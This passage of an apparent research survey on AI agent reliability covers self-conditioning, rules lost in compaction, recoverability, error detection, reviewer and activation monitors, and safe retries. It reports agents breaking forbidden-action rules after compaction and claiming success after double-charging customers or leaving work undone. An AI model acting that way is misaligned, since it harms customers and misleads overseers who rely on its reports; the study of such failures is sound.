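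Both effects appeared. The first was almost absent in very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were close to perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But they became less accurate as the researchers added wrong answers to the history. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

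Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. This may be because their training rewards correct answers more than plausible continuations, or because the history omits their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approach each turn more independently. For models without thinking, removing old turns from the context helped, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

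Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. In 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Large models that had to answer immediately could add no more than six. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are mainly historical.

Today's leading agents reason before they act, so self-conditioning probably affects them less. The running sum is a favorable case, though, because the model needs only the latest total. A programming agent has to build on its earlier work. If that work rests on a wrong assumption, reasoning about the next step may leave the assumption uncorrected.

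### A wrong value that persists

An error can also spread without causing any new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code, add two numbers, and flag the code if it had appeared before. Scoring each job separately showed which one failed.

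The model never got the count wrong in 8,000 steps, and errors in copying and adding stayed between about four and five per thousand steps. Recognizing repeated codes became harder, and the chance of a first error at any given step rose from 0.2% in the first half of the task to 1.1% in the second. The model still recognized codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier as well as before. The extra errors came from codes it had last seen at least 150 steps earlier, which could occur only late in the task, and from new codes that it wrongly flagged as repeats, which happened once in the first half and 39 times in the second. Part of the rise therefore reflects a task that gets harder as the list of codes grows, which a reader who saw only a plot of errors against steps could easily mistake for self-conditioning.

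When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the model's count went wrong in all 20 runs, while copying and adding changed little. In another experiment, Serval raised the count by 10 in one line of the model's record. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and did not correct it. When the harness supplied the true count before every message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

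This is a small-scale version of the invoice error. After the change, the model added one correctly each time, so checking each step individually would have found nothing wrong. A harness can prevent this by keeping exact values, such as counts and totals, outside the model and supplying them when needed.

Some reminders caused errors, however. Listing the codes already seen reduced errors in recognizing them but made the count wrong in every run. Repeating the rules before each record led to recognition errors in every run within 25 steps. These results come from one small model, and a larger one might do better, but they are a reason to test reminders before relying on them.

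### Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether an agent can manage the money and stock of a simulated vending machine business, where errors have lasting consequences. Each task is easy, but performance often deteriorated over long runs. Some runs derailed, and those rarely recovered. The failures had no clear link to when the context filled up.

*AutoVend* (2026) points out that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after the seller makes them. Errors in running a business therefore have time to do damage. An agent that wrongly records a delivery as complete could stop ordering and then base every later decision about prices and spending on stock that does not exist.

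The original results date from early 2025, so they do not show how often current agents derail. A second version extends the simulation to a full year, and in its Arena several agents compete, each with its own machine. These benchmarks mainly score agents on the money they make, which is little help in explaining why an agent succeeded or failed. An agent that makes slightly poor decisions all year could finish with the same balance as one that collapses in March.

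### Rules lost in a summary

A long run eventually produces more text than fits in the context. Many harnesses then use compaction, which replaces older parts of the record with a short summary. The summary usually describes the state of the task, but it may omit a rule that has not mattered recently. The wholesaler might tell the agent at the start never to email an address outside the customer list. Two hundred steps later, the agent may be working from a summary that lists the finished invoices but not the rule.

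*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested nine such rules, including a ban on email to outside addresses and a $100 limit on purchases. Each test gave the agent a rule, then other work, and finally a request that would break the rule. While the rule was in the context, none of the seven models broke it. After the harness compacted the record, they broke it in 30% of runs. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and zero for GLM-5.1. Models that had never received the rule carried out the forbidden request 47% of the time.

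Chen tested the effect of losing the rule separately from the effect of text length, much as Sinha and colleagues did with their doctored histories. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule that was visible in a long, uncompacted record. It broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and never when Chen put the rule back. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's.

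Compaction mostly affected rules specific to an organization. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points. Models tend to follow general safety rules, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, without being told, and violations of those rose by only 6 points. A developer who tested only the general rules could miss the problem. Repeated compaction increased violations further, to 78% after four rounds.

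Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so the 30% figure is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. In a separate test, violations fell from 28% to 7% when the limit on the summary rose from 15 words to 300. To fix this, Chen had the harness store each rule separately and insert it word for word after every compaction, which brought violations to zero. In a further test with three models, agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions. Unlike Serval's repeated rules, the harness inserts these only once per compaction, so they add little text.

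### When a run becomes unrecoverable

Recovery is useful only while the task can still be saved. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 3,843 runs of agents working on the command line, using seven models and three harnesses. They studied 1,794 of these runs closely, including 1,184 that had failed. A language model drafted notes on each run, and two people checked the drafts and settled the final labels.

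Three points were marked in each failed run: the decisive error, the first visible sign of trouble, and lock-in, after which the agent made no successful correction. Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, locked in by about step 12, and shown a visible sign by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, but about a fifth of the failures stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

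In one run, the agent tried to enter a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built a website in the wrong folder. It saw the first sign of trouble at step 23, when the version-control program found no project there. Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at step 6, but someone could presumably have moved the files even at step 23. Lock-in marks the point after which they saw no recovery, and they acknowledge that this does not prove recovery was impossible.

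Many successful runs also contained errors. In 71% of them, the agent recovered from at least one. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to a signal in 92% of successful runs and in only 37% of failed runs before lock-in. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, since a run whose agent responds well enough never locks in. After lock-in, 82% of failed runs continued without real progress. The most wasteful pattern was repairing the wrong problem, which fits Woods's description of systems that get stuck in outdated approaches.

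In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed failed runs up to successive steps and applied the benchmark's own solution at each point to see whether it would still work. The solution stopped working at some step in 7.6% of a coding agent's failures and 87.4% of a telecom support agent's. By this measure, it would still have worked in more than nine out of ten coding failures, even at the end of the run.

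Both figures are uncertain. The benchmark's solution contains no steps for undoing an agent's unwanted changes, so the telecom figure probably includes many failures that an agent could have repaired by reversing an action. The coding figure rises from 7.6% to 52.4% if the test is whether the reference code change can still be applied to the altered files. Naagarajan and Streif call this the less demanding test, so it should produce fewer unrecoverable runs, but they don't explain why it produces more.

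Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured whether the same agent could still succeed from a given step in a failed attempt. They took failed attempts to fix real software bugs, restored the agent's record and files as they stood at that step, and let it continue many times with the steps it had left. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates the chance of success from that step. They defined the point of no return as the step from which they could be confident that this chance stayed below 15%.

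All 47 failed runs of their main agent reached a point of no return. The largest drop in the chance of success typically came 28% of the way through the run, about six steps before that point. In 35 of the runs, the largest drop came no later than the agent's first change to the code, often while it was reading a file and settling on a wrong diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues relied on human judgment and also placed the typical decisive error in roughly the first quarter of the run.

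That agreement matters because judgments about individual steps can be poor. Shen and colleagues asked four AI models to mark the first mistake in each run, then restarted the agent just before and just after the marked steps. At 64 of the 95 steps they tested, the agent was no less likely to succeed when restarted after the step than before it. A human annotator did somewhat better, but the same was true of 5 of the 10 human-marked steps tested. The exact step numbers in Zhao and colleagues' study may therefore be less reliable than the general finding that failures start early.

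The replay and restart studies used different agents, but together they suggest that a coding agent can become unable to recover from its own error while someone with the right answer could still save the run. This favors bringing in a person or a different model before the agent uses up its budget.

### Reliability across repeated runs

A single run cannot show whether an agent would succeed again, or how well it would work if something around it broke. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore tested 14 models by running the same tasks repeatedly and under altered conditions. The tasks were customer-service tasks and open-ended questions from the GAIA benchmark. They grouped twelve measures into four dimensions, which are consistency (whether repeated runs give the same result), robustness (whether performance holds up under changed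 conditions), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how much harm its failures do).

One measure of robustness deals with technical faults. The researchers make tools time out or return errors, then compare accuracy with and without these faults:

fault robustness = accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults

The score is an agent's task completion rate with faults divided by its normal completion rate, capped at 1. An agent that completes 80% of tasks normally and 76% with faults scores 0.95. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which is maintained by the group that defined the score, 12 of 15 agents score at least 0.95.

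A high fault score does not mean that an agent recovers well from its own errors. The least accurate agent on the tracker completes only 16.7% of tasks but has a perfect fault score, because the faults did not reduce its low accuracy. A broken tool also usually returns an error message, whereas an agent that has adopted a wrong assumption may see no sign of the mistake for many steps. Agents coped less well than they did with faults when their instructions were reworded without changing the meaning, scoring from 0.76 to 0.96.

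Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of model releases while overall reliability improved only slightly. The tracker has since added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two newer Gemini models, with a similar result. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. Newer models have since been released, so the tracker does not show whether reliability still lags behind accuracy at the end of 2026.

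Some of the gap comes from the way the group measures reliability. Fault scores are already close to their maximum, so they can't rise much. Princeton University corrected the measure of consistent outcomes after readers found a mistake in the original formula. The measure is now (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. An agent that fails all five attempts scores 1. If a better version succeeds on three of the five, its score falls to 0.04. Progress on hard tasks can therefore lower measured consistency, even though most users would prefer the better agent.

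### Steady compounding and sudden derailment

A smooth decline in average success can hide sudden failures in individual runs. Under the p^t formula, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task. After 50 correct steps, its chance rises to 61%, but one fatal error then reduces it to zero. If the formula were right, every failed run would fail suddenly, even though average success would fall smoothly as tasks got longer.

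Shen and colleagues could check this because they measured the chance of success within each run. They call a failure a cliff if a single drop in that chance accounts for at least half of the total loss, and erosion otherwise. Their main agent had 17 cliffs and 30 erosions, and a weaker agent had 20 and 40. About two-thirds of the failures were therefore erosions, which contradicts the assumption that one error ruins a task and suggests that several errors often reduce the chance of success gradually.

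Some of the erosion may occur because an agent restarted late has fewer steps left. When Shen and colleagues restored the full step budget in ten of the main agent's runs, eight kept the same classification. The weaker agent often ran out of steps, so its figures are less convincing.

The study also covers only the minority of tasks that the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The main agent succeeded on all eight attempts at 77 of the 150 tasks and failed all eight at another 28. If the agent had the same chance of success on every task, equal to its 68% average, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts at only about seven tasks. For most tasks, the outcome depended much more on the task than on chance errors during the attempt. This supports the idea that a falling hazard rate can come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

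Self-conditioning is the clearest case of compounding, though the direct evidence for it comes mainly from models that do not reason before answering. Lost rules and corrupted counts fit sudden derailment better, because one event changes the information the agent works from, and the agent may carry out every later step correctly. The derailed runs in Vending-Bench look similar, but a final balance cannot confirm that they derailed suddenly. The coding failures that Zhao and colleagues studied often began with one false assumption, but the restart experiments suggest that the damage usually builds up over several steps.

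Sudden derailment is easier to guard against when the harness causes it, because the harness can check that the rules are still present each time it compacts the record. Erosion has no comparable event that could trigger a check.

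## How agents notice their own errors

An agent cannot start repairing an error until the agent, or something around it, detects that something is wrong. It then has to locate the cause and correct it. Halfway through the month's invoices, the wholesaler's agent might notice that the totals look high. It would then have to trace them back to its note about column C, change the note, and recalculate every draft. If it blamed the discount table instead, its repair would add a second error to the first.

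Detecting an error can be much easier than locating and explaining it. *BenchTrace* (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B whether something was wrong in snapshots of agent runs, where it was, and why it had happened. The models misjudged whether something was wrong in only 6% of snapshots, but answered all three questions correctly in fewer than 30%. Detection was easiest in hard tasks, where agents made obvious mistakes, and the models missed more errors in easier tasks, such as planning a group trip, where the errors were subtler.

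### Loud and silent errors

A loud error comes with a signal, such as an error message or a crash, while a silent error looks like an ordinary result. The doubled tax was a silent error because every calculation ran normally and produced a plausible total.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared how agents respond to tool faults that produce an error message and faults that don't. Six models worked through 24 tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and share trading, and in most runs Kraishan made one tool call go wrong in one of four ways. Three produced an error message, because the tool timed out, had disappeared or rejected a renamed parameter. In the fourth, the tool seemed to work but returned a wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60% or a list with an item missing. Another model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, judged from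 the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of runs with a loud fault and 58.8% of runs with a silent one. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the tool had worked properly. If they would have reported problems at that rate regardless of any fault, they noticed only about 44% of the silent faults and 88% of the loud ones.

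The three loud faults had detection rates within one percentage point of each other, even though each called for a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents react more to the error message than to the content of a result. An agent can read an error message without knowing anything about the task, but to notice a wrong value it has to compare that value with something else, for example by seeing that a fuel level exceeds the tank's capacity.

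Instructing agents to check every result did not help. Two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 59.6% of silent faults with the instruction and 60.6% without it. Kraishan contrasts this with an earlier study by Sun and colleagues, in which a short warning did improve detection. The models in that study judged a single result on request, while Kraishan's agents had to spot the problem during a task.

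Noticing a fault did not guarantee recovery. For a given type of fault, agents that noticed it recovered somewhat more often, but this link weakened once Kraishan accounted for differences between the models.

### Why a model's own review is weak

A model that rereads its answer gets more time but no new information. If it misread the question the first time, it may well misread it again, especially with its first answer now in the context. An outside check can add information the model lacked.

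*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) credits Huang and colleagues (2023) with showing that language models cannot reliably correct their own reasoning without outside information about whether the answer is right. Li gave three models 500 of the more complex problems from a set of grade-school mathematics questions, then asked each model to review its own wrong solutions.

| Model | Solved at first | Wrong solutions | Recognized as wrong | Corrected in one review | Corrected within three rounds |
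|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest model, corrected the smallest share of its errors. Li attributes this to stronger models making fewer but "deeper" errors. Most of GPT-3.5's mistakes were arithmetic slips, which the model can fix by rechecking its work. About three-quarters of DeepSeek's came from faulty logic or misunderstanding the problem, and fixing those requires starting again with a different approach.

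The evidence for this is thin and comes from three models that are now old. DeepSeek's 16.7% is five corrections out of 30, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 35%, which contains the whole interval for GPT-3.5. The models also classified their own errors, so a model that misunderstood a problem may have mislabeled its mistake. The problems a strong model gets wrong also tend to be the hardest, so any model would have difficulty correcting its errors on them.

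Claude 3 Haiku corrected more errors than it recognized, probably because solving a problem again sometimes gives the right answer by chance. This makes self-review look more useful than it is, because Li gave the models only wrong solutions, so trying again could not make the results worse. In ordinary use, a model may also replace right answers with wrong ones.

Li also had the models guess which step contained the error before correcting it. GPT-3.5 and Claude then corrected about half as many errors as before. Li writes that the hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek improved from five corrections to eight in the results.

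More recent work gives little reason to trust unaided review. The July 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues still describes self-correction as unreliable without external grounding. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* finds that self-correction methods can improve accuracy, but those methods include outside feedback and extra training as well as unaided review.

Reasoning models still seem to have trouble noticing and fixing their own errors. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight leading models on writing scientific test questions that followed set rules, then critiquing and revising them. The first drafts often contained no valid questions, revision helped only modestly, and models marketed for their reasoning did no better than the others.

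Kraishan compared three reasoning models with versions of the same models that answer without a long reasoning phase. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and they recovered at about the same rate. Reasoning protected models from self-conditioning in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, but it evidently does not ensure that they question a tool's output.

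This comparison may be unfair to reasoning models. Kraishan counted only what an agent wrote after the result, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as having missed it. The difference was clear only for Qwen, and the leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than any of those tested.

### Blindness to one's own mistakes

Models are better at finding errors in others' work than in their own. *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ReflecTool-Bench, a set of 968 annotated conversations in which an assistant uses tools, and tested 12 models on two tasks. In the first, a model diagnosed errors in other parties' conversations. In the second, it had to find and repair mistakes in its own earlier tool use. Scores were much lower on the second task. The models reliably spotted users' errors but struggled with the assistant's errors.

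Part of the drop may come from the extra work of repairing the mistake. *SecondChance* (2026) also notes that this benchmark and similar ones rely mostly on synthetic errors, which may differ from agents' real mistakes.

Two studies avoid that problem by using agents' real errors. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), six agents that operate a computer through its screen resumed their own failed runs partway through, without being told that anything was wrong. No agent recognized more than 44% of the errors it inherited, and all except Claude Opus 4.8 recognized less than 33%. Agents that did not recognize an error almost always continued without revisiting their earlier work. Even with three attempts, the best agent fully recovered in 25.5% of cases.

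An agent's success rate did not predict how often it recognized errors. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of tasks from a clean start but recognized only 8 to 19% of the errors it inherited, while OpenCUA-72B completed 5.1% of tasks and recognized 14 to 26% of the errors it inherited. A developer who chooses an agent by its success rate may therefore get one that rarely notices its errors.

*When to Intervene?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Agents recovered without help from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) in OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop software, and from 66 of 201 errors (32.8%) in web tasks. The two studies are compatible because they count different errors. Many errors in an ordinary run, such as a click that opens the wrong menu, are small and visible on the next screen. The failed runs in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* contain the errors that agents had already failed to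 correct.

Whether an agent notices its errors also depends on its model. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) used GPT-5.6 Terra to examine runs by Qwen3-8B, a small model. GPT-5.6 Terra found errors in 84% of the runs, and Qwen3-8B had later corrected only 19% of the faulty steps. Li and Cai build on this result to develop a method of training agents to recover.

Leading models also overrate their own work. In Hong's tests at Epoch AI, they preferred their own output to better human work. In an earlier round of tests, the best models met only about two-thirds of the grading criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). An agent choosing between its own draft and a colleague's correction might therefore keep the worse version.

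### Tests and comparisons of state

A test runs the agent's work and compares the result with an expected one. It is easy to repeat and reveals errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, but it catches only the mistakes its author thought of. Chen and colleagues report that a substantial share of the successes on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, came from weak tests or leaked answers instead of real fixes.

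Kraishan recommends using simple rules to test individual values as they enter the agent's context. A rule that fuel cannot exceed the tank's capacity would catch an impossibly high reading, but it would miss one that is 20% too low, because that number is still possible.

Another check compares the state the agent was supposed to produce with the state it produced. This catches an agent that reports finishing a job it didn't do, and can also catch side effects. *SecondChance* separately scores whether an agent corrected its error and whether it left protected data alone, since a repair can succeed at one and fail at the other.

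The intended state is hard to know because agents do not always do the same task in the same way. In Kraishan's experiments, two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. If a developer had saved the result of one successful run and required later runs to match it exactly, the check would have raised a false alarm in more than a third of healthy runs.

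It would also have missed most of the damage from silent faults. After a tool returned a wrong value, 60.4% of runs still matched the fault-free state, almost the same share as when there was no fault. The wrong value often affected only what the agent told the user, which a comparison of databases cannot detect. For the invoices, checking specific conditions would be better, such as whether each customer has one invoice and whether the total agrees with the orders.

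### A second model as reviewer

Developers often use another language model to judge whether a run succeeded. This model can catch problems that a fixed rule would miss, such as a reply that does not answer the customer's question. But its verdict is unreliable if the evidence it receives is incomplete or wrong.

Naagarajan and Streif tested a reviewer on silent failures in simulated customer service, where an agent typically gave up politely and left the customer's request undone. The reviewer, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, called 99% of runs failures. Naagarajan and Streif then ranked the runs by the reviewer's stated confidence and measured the AUROC, which is the chance that a monitor ranks a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one. The reviewer scored 0.433, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Success depended on the final state of the database,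 but the reviewer saw a conversation that could end with the same courteous handover whether the run succeeded or failed.

This was one model with one prompt, but Naagarajan and Streif cite a broader study of similar tasks in which none of five reviewers scored above 0.65 with any of five ways of prompting them. They had more success with a monitor that measures how far the agent's internal activations, the numbers the model computes before it acts, are from those of known successful runs. It scored 0.787, but only 0.624 on failures without any tool error. Using it requires access to the model's internals.

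Reviewers do better when they can check specific facts. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) reports that adding a verification step to the harness cut silent failures to zero in a controlled test. The tools behaved predictably and the harness handled failure types defined in advance, so the result does not carry over to unanticipated errors.

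A reviewer adds little if it misses the same errors as the agent. Kraishan's agents missed about 41% of silent faults. If a second model also missed 41%, but independently of the agent, only about 17% would get past both. If it missed exactly the same faults, 41% would still get through. Two copies of one model reading the same record are probably closer to the second case. A model from another developer may help, but giving the reviewer a source the agent did not use, such as the order system's totals, addresses the problem more directly.

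### Loop detectors and execution logs

A loop detector checks whether an agent is repeating itself. The simplest version counts identical calls, but it would rarely have fired in Kraishan's experiments, where agents made the same call with the same arguments three times in a row in at most 1.8% of runs after a fault. They called the same tool three times in a row, usually with different arguments, in up to 22.2% of runs. A detector that flagged every repeated use of a tool like this would interrupt many sensible retries.

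Loop detectors also miss agents that stop too early, because these agents may not repeat anything. On the silent failures that Naagarajan and Streif studied, a detector of repeated cycles had an AUROC of 0.670, better than the reviewing model's but well below the internal monitor's.

The execution log contains more information, since it records each call with its result, status and duration. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could diagnose faults from such logs. They put ten kinds of fault into five multi-agent applications, removed every trace of the fault labels, and gave the logs to four Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table shows how often a model's top three guesses included the right fault, for six of the ten kinds.

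| Fault | Evidence in the log | Correct out of 25, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | An error status | 23–25 |
| A request to another agent times out | A timeout error | 6–23 |
| A tool call repeats | At least three identical calls | 2–12 |
| A tool responds 15 seconds late | A long duration | 0–11 |
| A tool returns altered content | Content that differs from a normal run | 0–5 |
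| A safety check wrongly approves a request | An approval that looks normal | 0–1 |

The models again identified explicit errors easily but had great difficulty with wrong results that looked plausible. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of the five models, named the right fault as its first choice in 24.8% of cases and the right component in 31%. It got both right in only 22%, so finding the cause remained difficult even when the log showed that something had happened.

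DeepSeek found only two of the 25 repeated calls, though a short program could have counted them. Ordinary code should do this kind of exact counting, with exceptions for calls that are meant to repeat. In one log, the software made 1,591 identical calls just to check for new messages.

Giving the models the log of a normal run for comparison helped them detect faults that change something measurable. It raised Qwen3-14B's detection of oversized responses by 55 percentage points and of slow tools by 35. It did not help with wrongly approved requests, and detection of altered content fell by 5 to 15 points. Comparing two logs can reveal that a result changed, but not which version is correct.

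### What false alarms cost

More sensitive checks catch more errors but also interrupt more good work. When errors are rare, needless repairs can do more damage than the errors themselves, as the earlier calculation showed. People may also start to ignore alarms if most of them are false.

Naagarajan and Streif set their monitor to accept false alarms on 10% of successful runs. If 20 of 1,000 runs fail, the monitor would raise about 98 false alarms and at most 20 correct ones. They therefore recommend using it to decide which runs a person should review first, not to replace that review.

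A checker can get better at avoiding false alarms without getting much better at diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B recognized only one of 25 healthy runs as healthy, while Qwen3-14B recognized 24. Yet the larger model named the right fault first in 17.2% of faulty runs, barely more than the smaller model's 15.6%. A developer who judged them only on faulty runs would think they were almost equally useful.

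Even a correct alarm may be unnecessary if the agent is about to fix the error. According to *When to Intervene?*, agents that recognized an error usually did so about one step after making it, and in desktop tasks they recovered from 73.3% of recognized errors within two more steps. A harness could wait that long before interrupting.

Waiting to check for errors is riskier when they quickly become permanent, as they typically did in the failed command-line runs that Zhao and colleagues studied. An agent that opens the wrong menu can catch the mistake two steps later, but it has to finish checking 400 invoices before it sends them.

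## Retrying and undoing actions

Once an agent or its harness finds an error, it can retry the failed action, restore an earlier state, or take a new action that offsets the damage. Any of these can make things worse. For example, a retry may repeat an action that already took effect, and restoring an earlier state may erase correct work.

### A lost confirmation

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that renews a subscription for $1,200. The payment service charges the customer, but the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the agent. The agent sees only a timeout error, which it would also see if the request had never reached the service or if the service were still processing it.

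A blind retry sends a request again without checking what happened to the first one. This is the right thing to do if the first request never arrived. But if the first request was a $1,200 payment that went through, the retry charges the customer again, for a total of $2,400. The second request returns a normal confirmation, so the agent has no sign that it made a mistake.

An action is idempotent if carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. Setting a renewal date is idempotent, but charging a card is not. An idempotency key lets the agent retry a renewal payment without charging the card twice. The key is a unique label for that renewal, which the agent or harness sends with the first request and every retry. The service stores the label with the result. If a request arrives with a label the service has already stored, it returns the stored result instead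 of charging the card again.

The agent can also check the account before it retries. If it finds a $1,200 charge, it moves on; otherwise, it sends the request again. This fails when the first request is slow. If the charge takes 90 seconds to go through and the agent checks after 10, it finds nothing and sends a second request, and the customer pays twice.

The table shows how many times the customer pays, assuming that the service supports keys and lists its charges promptly.

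| What happened to the first request | Blind retry | Retry with the same key | Check, then retry if no charge appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | Once | Once | Once |
| The charge went through, but the confirmation was lost | Twice | Once | Once |
| The charge goes through after the check | Twice | Once | Twice |

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of slow requests. Until a delayed charge appears, the account looks the same as if the request had been lost. An agent that always retries a lost request within some period will therefore also retry a delayed one, if the delay is long enough. Checking works if the delay has a known limit. If the service guarantees that every request finishes within five minutes, the agent can wait that long, allow for any lag in the list of charges, and then check. Li notes that few services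 publish such a limit.

Li also tested nine recent models in LIMBO, a set of six simulated services, with instructions to carry out every action exactly once. When a confirmation was lost but the agent could check what had happened, the leading models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for weaker models. The leading models duplicated the action in 56% of runs when the first request was still in progress, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice. When the services accepted a key on every write, agents used the keys in 98% of runs, which reduced the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. A better model can therefore prevent duplicates after some lost confirmations, but preventing the rest requires a change to the service.

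In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. A developer who relied on the agents' own reports would have missed most of the double charges.

Keys also have to be handled correctly. In LIMBO, when every write accepted a key, all the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry. Sah and colleagues computed keys from the task and the details of the call, which keeps the key stable but treats two identical calls in one task as the same action. If a customer meant to buy the same item twice, the service would ignore the second purchase.

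Keys also expire. The payment company Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in the first version of its interface, according to its guide *Advanced error handling*. After that, a request with the old key may create a new charge, so Stripe tells developers to stop retrying and find out what happened to the original request. An agent that loses its connection on Friday and resumes on Monday could charge the customer again even if it reuses the original key.

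### What UndoBench measured

UndoBench separates the ability to do a task from the ability to recover when something breaks. Each trial is a pair of runs from the same starting conditions, one normal and one with a fault. The recovery rate counts only the pairs in which the normal run succeeded:

recovery rate = pairs in which both runs succeeded / pairs in which the normal run succeeded

The main experiment used 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription, changing a database and paging an engineer. Each normal run was paired with a faulty run, in which the service made the change but the agent never received the confirmation. Agents succeeded in 83.5% of the 2,880 normal runs. In the pairs where the normal run succeeded, agents recovered from the fault 46.7% of the time. This figure combines three recovery methods. Blind retry, which repeats an action without checking whether it already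 happened, had a recovery rate of 42.8% and duplicated an action in 53.3% of its trials.

These rates depend heavily on the services Sah and colleagues chose. Five workflows used services with no protection against repeats, and blind retry duplicated the action every time. In three others, a repeat did no harm because it either overwrote a setting with the same value or was rejected by a rule. Keys raised the recovery rate to 53.5%, but only three of the 12 workflows used a service that supported them. In one of those three, the subscription renewal, recovery rose from 40% to 100%.

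The main experiment used two small, old models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Sah and colleagues then tested two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The newer models succeeded in 79.2% of normal runs, but with blind retry they recovered in only 21.5% of competent pairs and duplicated an action in 58.4% of trials.

This seems to contradict Li's finding that leading models almost never duplicate an action after a lost confirmation. The likely explanation is that blind retry in UndoBench repeats a failed call up to three times after any error, which leaves the model little chance to check first. Similarly, Li found that when software retried automatically without telling the model, the share of runs in which every action took effect exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. UndoBench's blind-retry results therefore reflect a common harness design more than the models' judgment.

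When the researchers gave all 12 workflows a service that supported keys, the commercial models recovered in 97.2% of competent pairs and never duplicated an action. Most of the 21 remaining failures occurred because the model provider returned an invalid response before the agent had done anything.

The timing of the fault matters as much as the recovery method. Sah and colleagues compared faults that occurred before, during and after a change in four workflows, again with the commercial models. The table gives recovery rates among competent pairs.

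| Method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Idempotency keys | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check, then retry | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

If a fault occurs before the change, repeating the request is safe because nothing has happened yet. A fault during the change leaves it half done, and neither the original request nor an idempotency key can deal with that. Checking the state first completely solved one of the four workflows but did not solve the other three at all. In one of those three, an interrupted operation had left a lock file that blocked further attempts. The agent needed a way to remove the file, which checking the state did not provide.

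In a test across all 12 workflows, checking before retrying led to recovery in every competent pair, but partly because of the test's design. In seven workflows, the check could not show whether the change had happened, so the agent did not retry. That was always correct because the service had always made the change. If the request had been lost, not retrying would have left the subscription unpaid. LIMBO avoids this problem by giving agents identical errors for requests that took effect and requests that did not.

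### Avoiding duplicates and knowing the outcome

Even if a customer pays only once, an agent that has no record of the payment might never activate the subscription, or might tell the customer that the renewal failed.

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested this with a harness that records each action in a ledger before sending it and marks it complete afterwards. If the harness crashes in between, it finds the unfinished entry when it restarts and checks with the service whether the action took effect. Xu calls this check reconciliation.

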